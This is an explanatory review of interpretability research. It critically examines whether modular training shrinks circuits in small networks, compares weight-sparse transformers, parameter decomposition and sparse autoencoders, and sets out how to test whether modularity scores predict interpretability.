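Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) first reported the circuit results in a workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 and an MLP on MNIST for one epoch (one pass through the data), clustered a layer of each network by its weights, and then trained for ten more epochs with the modularity term. The clustered layer reached a score of 0.99, and the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones.

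They then pruned both the modular and the ordinary network separately for each of the ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuit was larger for every class, by 33% to 90%. The ten increases average 61.25%, the figure reported in all versions of the work. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuit was again larger for every digit, by 8% to 68%, with an average of about 37.5%.

All twenty comparisons went the same way. That would be unlikely to happen by chance if they were independent, but the ten classes share the same pair of networks. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network happened to need large circuits for reasons unrelated to modularity, all ten comparisons would favor the modular one. The 2025 paper repeats the average of 61.25%, presumably from the same experiment rather than a replication.

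The precision of that figure is also misleading. The ten increases all correspond to ratios of small whole numbers, such as 13/7 for 85.7% and 14/9 for 55.6%, which suggests that the circuit sizes were measured coarsely. The 2024 paper describes its pruning criterion only as based on loss and accuracy. It doesn't report how faithful each circuit was, so some of the difference in size might come from differences in faithfulness.

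In their 2025 work, Golechha and colleagues extended the training to transformers but did not measure circuit sizes there. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the same kind of problem Liu and colleagues used. It solved the task with every component fully clusterable, meaning that no weight crossed between groups. The patterns in its embeddings closely resembled those that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary transformer, so Golechha and colleagues conclude that it had learned the same algorithm. In this case, modularity changed the layout of the computation, but an analyst would apparently still have to understand the same algorithm.

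They also measured how far C could rise in each layer of GPT-2 before performance dropped. The matrices that carry information into the MLP layers could become more modular than those that carry it out, except in the first layer. Training all the matrices to be equally modular may therefore reduce performance more than necessary.

### Whether the modules specialized

Smaller circuits would be easier to explain if each module had specialized in certain classes. The early versions of the work claimed, based on ablations, that the modules had done so. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was enough to recognize trucks, and the network did badly on trucks without it. Another module had the same role for deer.

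These results lacked a baseline because Golechha and colleagues (2024) showed the class accuracies only for the modular network. Any division of a layer into four groups will make some classes depend more on one group than another. To show that modular training caused the specialization, they needed to divide an ordinary network in the same way and find less specialization.

In the revised 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the claim, reporting that modular CNNs, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models don't specialize more than ordinary ones. They kept the result about smaller circuits but removed from the title the statement that modularity aids interpretability.

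Such data can easily mislead, as one of the language model results shows. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with four modules and selected inputs that the complete model got right. According to the first 2025 version of their paper, most inputs needed only one or two modules in the modular network, while many needed three or four in the ordinary one. But according to the revised version, the numbers count how many of the four modules fail when working alone. A count of one therefore means that each of the other three modules can handle the input alone.

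Many inputs with a count of one mean that the modular network's modules are largely interchangeable rather than specialized. About 30% of inputs in the ordinary network had a count of four, compared with about 1% in the modular network. No single module was enough for those inputs, but the network did not necessarily need all four. The modules may matter little for many predictions, because the attention layers keep working while most of the MLP modules are off.

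### The argument from linear regions

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect modular networks to be simpler. A network of ReLU neurons divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each one. The boundaries lie where a neuron switches on or off. Fewer regions would mean a simpler function, so they try to show that modularity reduces the maximum number of regions.

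Suppose a layer with *m* neurons feeds a layer with *n* neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, so the two layers have at most 2<sup>m</sup> × 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. When the second layer is split into separate modules of n<sub>1</sub>, …, n<sub>k</sub> neurons, Golechha and colleagues replace 2<sup>n</sup> with the sum 2<sup>n<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + 2<sup>n<sub>k</sub></sup>, which is far smaller.

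This is a mistake, because the numbers of patterns multiply instead of adding. Suppose the first module has two neurons that switch on when inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, respectively, are positive, and the second has two that do the same for x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub>. Each module has four patterns, and any pattern in one can occur with any pattern in the other, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 joint patterns and 16 regions, not 4 + 4 = 8. Four neurons without modules also have at most 16. In the experiments, the 64-neuron layers are divided into four modules of 16 neurons. Each module has at most 2<sup>16</sup> patterns, so the layer has at most (2<sup>16</sup>)<sup>4</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup>, the same bound as for an undivided layer.

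Modularity can lower the maximum number of regions when a layer has more neurons than inputs, but by much less than adding the modules' counts would suggest. Ten neurons that all read the same four inputs can create at most 386 regions. If they form two modules of five neurons, each reading a separate pair of inputs, each module can create at most 16 regions. The layer can then create up to 16 × 16 = 256 regions, whereas adding the counts would give 32.

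The sum does describe the analyst's workload, since someone who studies the two small modules separately has only 4 + 4 = 8 cases to examine. But this doesn't make the network's function simpler, so it gives no independent reason to expect smaller circuits. (Golechha and colleagues make a related argument about the search space for sparse dictionaries.)

### Whether the modular layer is just a sparse one

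Raising C pushes the weights between groups toward zero. At a C of 0.99 with four equal groups, a typical weight between groups is about 6% as large as a typical weight within a group. Pruning can delete such small weights with almost no effect on performance, so circuits would probably be smaller even if the groups were meaningless.

Golechha and colleagues reject this explanation for the CIFAR-10 result because the penalty affects only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or about 0.4%. They consider this too few to explain a 61% difference in circuit size.

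The count seems to include the wrong weights. The clustered layer connects 64 neurons to 64 others, so it has 4,096 weights. With four groups of 16 on each side, 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 weights lie inside the groups. Training pushes the remaining 3,072, which run between groups, toward zero. These make up about 1.1% of the network.

That is still a small share of the network, but the circuits are also tiny. The chart of CIFAR-10 results in the 2024 paper by Golechha and colleagues only goes up to 1% of the network, or about 2,700 parameters, so the weights pushed toward zero outnumber the parameters in any of the circuits.

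For example, suppose the ordinary network's circuit for one class contains 0.8% of the parameters, or about 2,170, and is 61% larger than the modular network's circuit. The modular circuit then has about 1,350 parameters, or about 820 fewer. Sparsity in this layer would explain the whole difference if the ordinary circuit used about 820 of the 3,072 weights that modular training removes. The papers don't break down the circuits by layer, so we don't know whether it did, but the argument from 0.4% doesn't rule it out.

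The MNIST result also shows that the share of the network these weights make up is a poor predictor of the difference in circuit size. There are 3,072 of these weights in both networks, but they make up a larger share of the MNIST network (about 5.6%) because it is smaller. The difference in circuit size is nevertheless smaller on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Asking when modules would help more than the same number of randomly placed zeros would better separate the two explanations. In the modular layer, each neuron effectively receives input from the 16 neurons in its group. Suppose each neuron in another, equally sparse layer receives input from 16 neurons chosen at random from the 64. The table shows how many neurons in the previous layer a circuit would depend on before any further pruning.

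| Neurons the circuit uses in this layer | Modular layer | Randomly sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 16 |
| Two in the same module | 16 | about 28 |
| Two in different modules | 32 | about 28 |
| Four in the same module | 16 | about 44 |
| Four in four different modules | 64 | about 44 |

The modular layer allows a smaller circuit only if the neurons for a class are concentrated in a few modules. Otherwise, random sparsity gives a slightly smaller one. Concentration could shrink the circuit a lot, because every neuron in the previous layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 4,096 incoming weights. But the specialization tests measured this kind of concentration, and the revised paper reports no more of it in modular networks than in ordinary ones. Sparsity is therefore the more likely explanation for the smaller circuits.

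A simple control experiment could settle whether the groups themselves make circuits smaller. Researchers would train a third network with a penalty on 3,072 randomly chosen weights in the same layer, strong enough to shrink them as much as modular training does. If this network's circuits were as small as the modular network's, the groups would have contributed nothing to the reduction. Training several networks of each kind would also show how much circuit size varies by chance. The networks are small, so the experiment would take little compute.

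### Sparse networks without a reward for modules

The best evidence that sparsity can shrink circuits comes from language models whose training didn't reward any grouping of neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations non-zero.

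They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, with a loss of 0.15. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The units of these circuits are single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to. Every non-zero weight between two units counts as an edge.

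Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges. This is a better comparison than the ones for modular training because it holds the model's overall ability and the circuit's performance fixed. It also counts edges instead of measuring the circuit as a share of the network. A share would have automatically favored the sparse model, since adding zeros to a network makes any circuit a smaller part of it.

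The researchers checked that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When they ablated only the few units in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply. They also chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day trying to understand each by hand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

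Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make mistakes, as they had expected. These successful predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than circuit size, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy.

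The factor of 16 that Gao and colleagues found isn't directly comparable to the factor of 1.6 that Golechha and colleagues found, because the two studies used different kinds of networks, tasks and circuit units. But Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits without rewarding modules. Their models might still have become more modular, as pruned networks often do, but Gao and colleagues don't report a modularity score.

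Some of their edge counts suggest that a small circuit needn't be an isolated module. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, but the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 connect the components to parts of the network that this task doesn't need. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, but a simplified diagram of the circuit needs only four edges. An algorithm that groups neurons by their connections might not put either circuit in a group of its own, yet both were small enough for a person to understand. These counts don't determine the n-cut, which depends on the weights of the connections.

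The number of connections between a circuit and the rest of the network matters for some interpretability work. Gao and colleagues hope that analysts will eventually find circuits by following edges, without choosing a task first. They are optimistic about this for the string-closing circuit, but think it would be difficult for the bracket circuit because so many edges lead out of it. Modularity could help with this kind of search even if it has no effect on circuit size.

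*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examined whether single weights in such models have a describable role. It covered one of the coding models from Gao and colleagues, a matched sparse and dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, up to 20–30% of the most influential non-zero weights had an interpretable description, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones. So the advantage of sparsity isn't limited to circuits chosen for particular tasks, although most of the influential weights still had no such description.

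Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Barez and colleagues describe it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

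A team with ten finished networks can't retrain them all this way. Gao and colleagues have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using small networks called bridges to translate between their activations. In one case, they changed a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and applying the translated change to the dense model made it more likely to use the other mark. A second example, involving colons at the end of a line, worked less well. These results are preliminary, and they don't show which dense networks would be easiest to translate.

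### From trained modularity to ranking ordinary networks

Even if a control experiment showed that modularity itself makes circuits smaller, that wouldn't establish that a modularity score can rank the team's ten networks. Golechha and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks whose C was close to 1. Ordinary networks probably all score near the bottom of that range, as Pythia-70m did before fine-tuning. A difference between these extremes is weak evidence that, with four groups, a network at 0.30 has smaller circuits than one at 0.26.

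Circuit size might change little with C when C is low, just as specialization changed little with Q when Q was low in Béna and Goodman's experiment. Researchers could check this by stopping the modular training at different values of C and measuring circuit size at each. Golechha and colleagues found that their results were stable when they varied λ, but they don't report circuit sizes for partly modular networks.

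## Sparse dictionaries and parameter decompositions

A modularity score would be more useful if it also predicted how well sparse dictionaries and parameter decompositions work, since both methods are meant to find better units than neurons. No study found as of October 2026 compares such a score with the quality of sparse dictionaries, and the main papers on parameter decomposition define their goals without mentioning clusterability. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it suggests that a score computed on neurons has little to do with how well either method works.

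Golechha and colleagues suggest training sparse autoencoders on modular networks in future work. A related experiment in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) compares one dictionary for a whole set of activations with four smaller dictionaries. It divides the inputs by subject, using known labels, and doesn't divide the neurons. Each small dictionary also has 256 directions and only about 50 training examples, so it could simply store the examples.

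### The search-space argument

Golechha and colleagues expect modular networks to suit sparse autoencoders because they think a modular layer has room for fewer nearly perpendicular directions, and so for fewer features. They argue that when a layer consists of separate modules with n<sub>1</sub>, …, n<sub>k</sub> neurons, this number falls from

e<sup>n<sub>1</sub> + … + n<sub>k</sub></sup> to e<sup>n<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>n<sub>k</sub></sup>

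A sparse autoencoder would then have exponentially fewer directions to search.

These formulas leave out a constant that matters in practice. The theorem behind them, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees room for about e<sup>ε²n/8</sup> directions, where ε is the tolerated error. With ε at 0.5, that is about 26 billion directions for a layer of 768 neurons, and about 1,600 in total for four modules of 192. For the 64-neuron layers in Golechha and colleagues' image classifiers, the guarantee is only seven directions, which is useless because 64 exactly perpendicular directions fit.

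The bigger problem is that the sum counts only directions confined to one module, and modular weights don't force features to be confined this way. The identity matrix, for example, copies each neuron's activation to one neuron in the next layer. It is as modular as a weight matrix can be, since every neuron has a single connection. But it copies every pattern of activations, including patterns that spread across all the modules, so the next layer can hold as many features as before.

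*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a network like this, which compresses five features into two neurons, passes them through an identity matrix, and then reconstructs them. If each neuron is a module, only four directions lie within a single module, a positive and a negative one for each neuron. The five features point in five different directions, so at least one must use both modules.

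The argument does work when each feature depends on information that only one module receives. This would be true if the modules stayed separate from the input onward, like the four channels that Qian and colleagues produced. But in the image classifiers of Golechha and colleagues, only one layer was modular, and earlier layers could send the same information to every module. Suppose a picture of a truck activates three modules. A dictionary for the whole layer would probably have one direction for trucks that covers all three, since dictionaries are trained to use few active directions. Separate dictionaries for the modules would have three entries, and the analyst would have to work out that they belong together. Golechha and colleagues found no more specialization in modular networks than in ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt that the modular networks' features were confined to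 single modules.

Even when the condition holds, the practical saving is much less than exponential, because a sparse autoencoder learns its directions by gradient descent rather than trying every possible one. For 768 neurons and a dictionary with 64 times as many entries, the autoencoder has about 75 million weights. Four separate autoencoders for modules of 192 neurons, with the same total number of entries, have about 19 million, a useful fourfold reduction that matches the number of modules.

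### A basis chosen for sparse interactions

One response to the problem with neurons is to change the units before looking for modules. One can describe a layer's activations using any complete set of directions (a basis), just as one can describe a position on a map using axes other than north and east. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) looks for the basis in which features in neighboring layers interact as little as possible.

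They start at the output and work backward. In each layer, they find the directions along which the activations vary most (the principal components), drop directions with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have equal variation. They then measure how strongly the next layer responds to small changes along each direction, and rotate the basis to line up with the directions that have the largest effects. This step also removes directions that have no effect on the next layer, even if the activations vary a lot along them.

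In the resulting graph, each node is a direction and each edge measures how much one direction contributes to another on real data. A graph of weights does not measure this contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues divided the graph into modules by maximizing Q, using the logarithms of the edge strengths.

They compared their basis with plain principal components in five small transformers trained on addition with remainder. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so ideally each module would handle one frequency. This mostly happened in the simplest network after they adjusted a clustering setting, but the modules in the other four were less clear.

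In these networks, sparser interactions didn't reliably come with purer features. Across the attention layer, the new basis always needed fewer interactions than principal components to keep 99.9% accuracy. But in three networks, the two bases tied on how many of their most important directions represented almost entirely one frequency. Principal components had slightly more of these directions in a fourth network (16 against 14), and the new basis had many more in a fifth (13 against 5).

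The results were more encouraging for five small image classifiers, where the new basis needed fewer interactions in every layer of every network. In the network shown in detail, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. The basis also had a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several. Setting that direction to the correct value for each picture raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the direction had been interpreted correctly.

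The method failed on language models. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT-2 small in either basis without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but the remaining graph was still fairly dense. The features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the graphs showed no evidence of modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the method failed because it allows no more features than the layer has dimensions, while language models may store many more in superposition.

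This is the closest anyone has come to studying modularity and feature quality together. It doesn't test the ranking claim, though, because it compares two bases within each network and uses Q to find modules, not to rank networks. The failure on language models could mean either that these models have little modular structure or that they have plenty that this basis doesn't reveal.

### How parameter decompositions measure faithfulness

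*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates parameter decomposition with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one component of the network's parameters. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

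Their method measures parameter faithfulness by the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. In one respect, this is stricter than matching the network's behavior, because two networks with different weights can behave identically. But it is easy to satisfy, since the parts add up to the original weights under almost any way of dividing them. The decomposition is informative only because the method also trains the components to be simple and to reproduce the network's output with few of them active on any input.

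*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced the compute the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction from the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. For every input, a small auxiliary network predicts how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and penalizes any resulting change in the network's output. A second penalty pushes the importances toward zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if the output depends on it.

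Random ablations can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. For example, two subcomponents might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore also used an optimizer to search for the most damaging ablations. They applied the method to a four-layer language model and obtained about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token.

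This decomposition looks more faithful under some kinds of ablation than others. The original model's loss was 2.71. The last column shows the fraction of the original training computation needed to reach the same loss.

| Treatment of unimportant subcomponents | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Shrunk by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| All removed (importance of 0) | 2.94 | 11.8% |

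The differences are even larger for optimized ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found that these ablations changed the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.8 after 20 steps of optimization, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that a decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but a comparison between networks would have to use the same number of steps for each.

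A good outcome for a modularity score to predict would be the loss under a fixed kind of ablation, with a fixed number of active subcomponents. Whether the components add up to the weights can't be used, because in the 2026 method an extra component for each matrix contains whatever the others leave out, so the sum is exact for every network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a variant that reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights. Researchers have decomposed only a few toy models and small language models so far, far too few to test whether modularity scores correlate with the loss.

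The training objectives of these methods don't depend on the clusterability of the original weights. None of the 2026 method's five loss terms depends on whether neurons form weakly connected groups. Its optional clustering step is designed to group subcomponents that the network tends to use on the same inputs, not neurons with strong connections.

### Why a score on neurons may miss these units

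A toy network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* shows how far the two kinds of grouping can differ. It computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each function uses several neurons and each neuron contributes to several functions. The method split the weights leading into these neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Clustering the neurons couldn't produce this result, because 50 neurons form at most 50 groups. The paper doesn't report an n-cut for this network, but any n-cut would be computed from groups that don't match the 100 functions.

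The n-cut can even change completely while the quality of a decomposition stays the same. The toy network that stores features in a small hidden layer computes

output = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

where W is the matrix of weights into the hidden neurons and W<sup>T</sup> is its transpose. If one rotates the hidden layer, W<sup>T</sup>W stays the same, so the output does too. Suppose a network of this kind stores four features in two neurons. Two features point in opposite directions along the first neuron, and the other two do the same along the second. Each feature then connects to only one neuron, so the network falls into two separate groups and its n-cut is 0, the best possible value.

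Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees connects every feature equally strongly to both neurons, so any split into two groups gives an n-cut of at least 1. But a parameter decomposition still has one component per feature, with the same effects on the output when ablated, and a sparse dictionary still has one direction per feature, with the same sparsity and reconstruction error. A team that ranked the original and rotated networks by n-cut would strongly prefer one of them, even though both methods decompose the two networks equally well.

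The example exaggerates the problem for ordinary networks, because its hidden neurons have no nonlinear function and can therefore be rotated freely. Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons usually changes what the network computes, so the division into neurons is less arbitrary there. In language models, the freedom to rotate exists mostly in the main stream of activations, which many sparse dictionaries describe. Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks by subspaces but not by neurons, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to networks that someone has rotated on purpose.

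### Dictionaries trained on random networks

If training makes a network both more modular and easier to interpret, trained networks should at least get better modularity scores and dictionary scores than random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that their dictionary scores are often no better.

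They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of them. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and either kept the learned embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or randomized those too. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so its inputs carried no consistent information.

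Another language model then described 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing (the test with marked words). In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar too. The gap was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games.

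Dictionaries can work on random networks, possibly because much of the structure they find comes from the text. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sparse combination of the same features, but with new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on features that it did not compute. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

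They don't conclude that dictionaries fail to find learned features in trained models. A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate trained models from randomized ones. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, whereas in randomized models most features still responded to only one or a few. The explanation scores didn't reflect this difference, because a description like "activates on the word *river*" is easy to get right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

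By contrast, Filan and colleagues found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, and often more clusterable than their own shuffled copies. Replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance is much like shuffling them, since both roughly preserve the weights' sizes but destroy their arrangement. Destroying this arrangement often raises n-cut, which means lower clusterability, but seems to leave explanation scores almost the same in large models. If both results hold within one kind of network, the two measures can't give matching comparisons of trained and random networks. This is an inference across architectures, because Filan and colleagues studied image classifiers, Heap and colleagues studied language models, and neither group measured both quantities on the same networks.

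The disagreement probably has more to do with explanation scores, which are also very noisy for single features, than with n-cut. A measure of interpretability that rates a trained network and a random one about equally is missing something important. The disagreement also doesn't show how the two measures would compare among the team's ten networks, all of which are trained. Even if the measures had agreed on trained versus random networks, that would be weak evidence. The range of tokens that activate a feature separates trained networks from random ones, and n-cut often does too, so token range and n-cut could correlate across a mixed collection even if n-cut predicted nothing among trained networks.

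If a modularity score predicts any property of dictionaries, that property is more likely to be ablation sparsity than the explanation score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that sparsity and reconstruction error aren't goals in themselves, because a dictionary with unlimited entries could reconstruct every activation with a single active direction and reveal nothing. One of the measures it uses instead is ablation sparsity, which is high if removing one feature changes only a few of the network's outputs. One would expect most features to have such limited effects in a network whose parts interact little. To predict ablation sparsity, though, the modularity score might have to use interactions between features instead of weights between neurons.

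## What a fair predictive test requires

We found no direct test of the ranking claim (that networks with better modularity scores are easier to interpret). But researchers have run large tests of a similar kind on scores meant to predict how well a network performs on new data, and these show what could go wrong in a test of modularity scores.

### The procedure

A fair test could have six steps:

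1. Train about a hundred networks or more, varying the random seed, regularization, task and architecture. Stop training each network at about the same level of performance.
2. Write down one modularity score with all its settings, one main interpretability outcome, and the direction of the expected result.
3. Compute the score for every network, along with cheap rivals such as the number of non-zero weights.
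4. Measure the outcome with a fixed automated pipeline, or with analysts who don't know the scores.
5. Check whether the score ranks the networks correctly, and whether it adds anything to the rivals.
6. Apply the resulting forecasting rule, unchanged, to a family of networks that nobody used in the earlier steps.

Writing the plan down first matters because there are many scores and outcomes to choose from. Three scores and four outcomes give 12 correlations. If there were no real link and the 12 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Hod and colleagues tested many combinations of network and clustering method, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Researchers testing several scores could do the same.

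Analysts shouldn't know a network's modularity score, because someone who expects a modular network to be simple may stop searching sooner or accept a slightly less faithful circuit. An automated pipeline avoids this bias only if nobody adjusts its settings for individual networks after seeing the results.

Having people study some of the circuits would also help. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani warns that modular training might make a network so sparse that each remaining neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs. Such a network's circuits would be hard to read, but it would score well on a test that measured only circuit size because the circuits would be small.

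### A model from research on generalization

A network's generalization gap is how much higher its error rate is on new data than on its training data, and a network with a small gap generalizes well. Theorists have proposed many complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network that should be low when the gap is small. Most papers that proposed a measure tested it on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on thousands of networks.

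"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" used three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and optimizer. It trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss could have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. An interpretability study would need a similar rule, since a network that has learned less may have simpler circuits.

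Jiang and colleagues compared rankings by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

But a measure can get a good τ for an uninteresting reason. In their collection, a measure that records only how deep a network is, and ranks networks of equal depth at random, would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. This way, the depth measure gets only 0.11, because it ranks networks at random in the groups for the other six settings.

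The same thing could easily happen with modularity. Suppose researchers train three networks with an L1 penalty and three without, and the penalized networks all have better modularity scores and smaller circuits than the others. Within each group, however, a better score always goes with larger circuits. Of the 15 pairs, the score correctly orders the nine that mix the groups and reverses the other six, so τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. The team would be more inclined to use the score after seeing a positive τ. But if its ten networks all came from one of these training methods, the team would then choose the worst of them.

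Several measures with good theoretical motivation failed in the study by Jiang and colleagues. One came from a mathematical bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input. Higher values should allow larger generalization gaps, but they tended to occur with smaller ones (τ = −0.537), and the correlation was negative for all seven settings. Measures of sharpness, which is high if a small change to the weights makes the network fail on its training data, did best. One of these had a τ of 0.484 overall and 0.516 when averaged over the settings. No theorem connects modularity with interpretability, so there is even less reason to assume that their correlation has the expected sign.

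They also tested how much information each measure added beyond the training settings. For pairs of networks, they calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much it helps to know which network has the higher measure when predicting which has the larger gap. They repeated the calculation with some of the settings already known. The stretching measure scored 0.22 when they accounted for batch size but only 0.08 when they accounted for depth, so most of its information was about depth. A test of modularity would need to account for the strength of pruning and regularization in the same way.

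To judge how hard the ranking task was, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise. An interpretability study could measure the outcome twice for each network and correlate the two sets of results, which would show the extent to which noise limits any predictor.

### Averages that hide failures

A measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that researchers should look at the worst case as well. They compared pairs of recipes that differed in one setting, such as two layers instead of three. With ten seeds for each recipe, every comparison had 100 pairs of networks. For each comparison they computed

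sign error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

where G and G′ are the two networks' generalization gaps, C and C′ are the values of the measure, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A pair contributes 0 if the measure ranks it correctly and 1 if not, so the sign error is the share of pairs that the measure gets wrong. (In practice, they weighted the pairs by the difference in their gaps.)

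For example, a measure might get 5% of pairs wrong in nine comparisons and all of them wrong in a tenth. Its average sign error would be only 14.5%, but its worst would be 100%. Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures, and each was always wrong in at least one comparison. One measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four well, but failed completely from four to five.

That standard is stricter than the team with ten networks needs. Dziugaite and colleagues wanted a theory of generalization, which should hold everywhere they test it. The team needs only a score that works for its own kind of network, and could use the failures to learn where the score is unreliable.

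The worst of many comparisons will also look bad by chance if the outcome is noisy. To limit this, Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by less than the noise. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons in which only the width changed. Interpretability outcomes are probably noisier than test accuracy, so a modularity study might have to discard a larger share.

The two studies also disagree in places, which is a good reason to test a score on new families of networks. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, but in the later study no measure did much better than chance on average. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs didn't. Similarly, a modularity score could work only for networks trained with dropout, especially since dropout raises clusterability.

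To check whether modularity predicts interpretability in new families of networks, researchers could fit a forecasting rule on all families but one, test it on the remaining family, and repeat this for each family. The rule should rank networks by n-cut, a measure of modularity, within each family, because n-cuts from different architectures aren't comparable. Researchers should still leave one family out of all these tests until the end, since they might otherwise adjust the rule until it works on every family.

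Path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path through a network, did fairly well in the 2019 study, with a τ of 0.373 and positive results for all seven settings. But Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training could completely change its behavior. They trained a large image classifier on increasing amounts of data. With one common optimizer, the path norm started around 100,000 and fell steadily. With another at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Dividing the second optimizer's learning rate by ten raised the path norm to between 100,000 and 1,000,000, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely changed.

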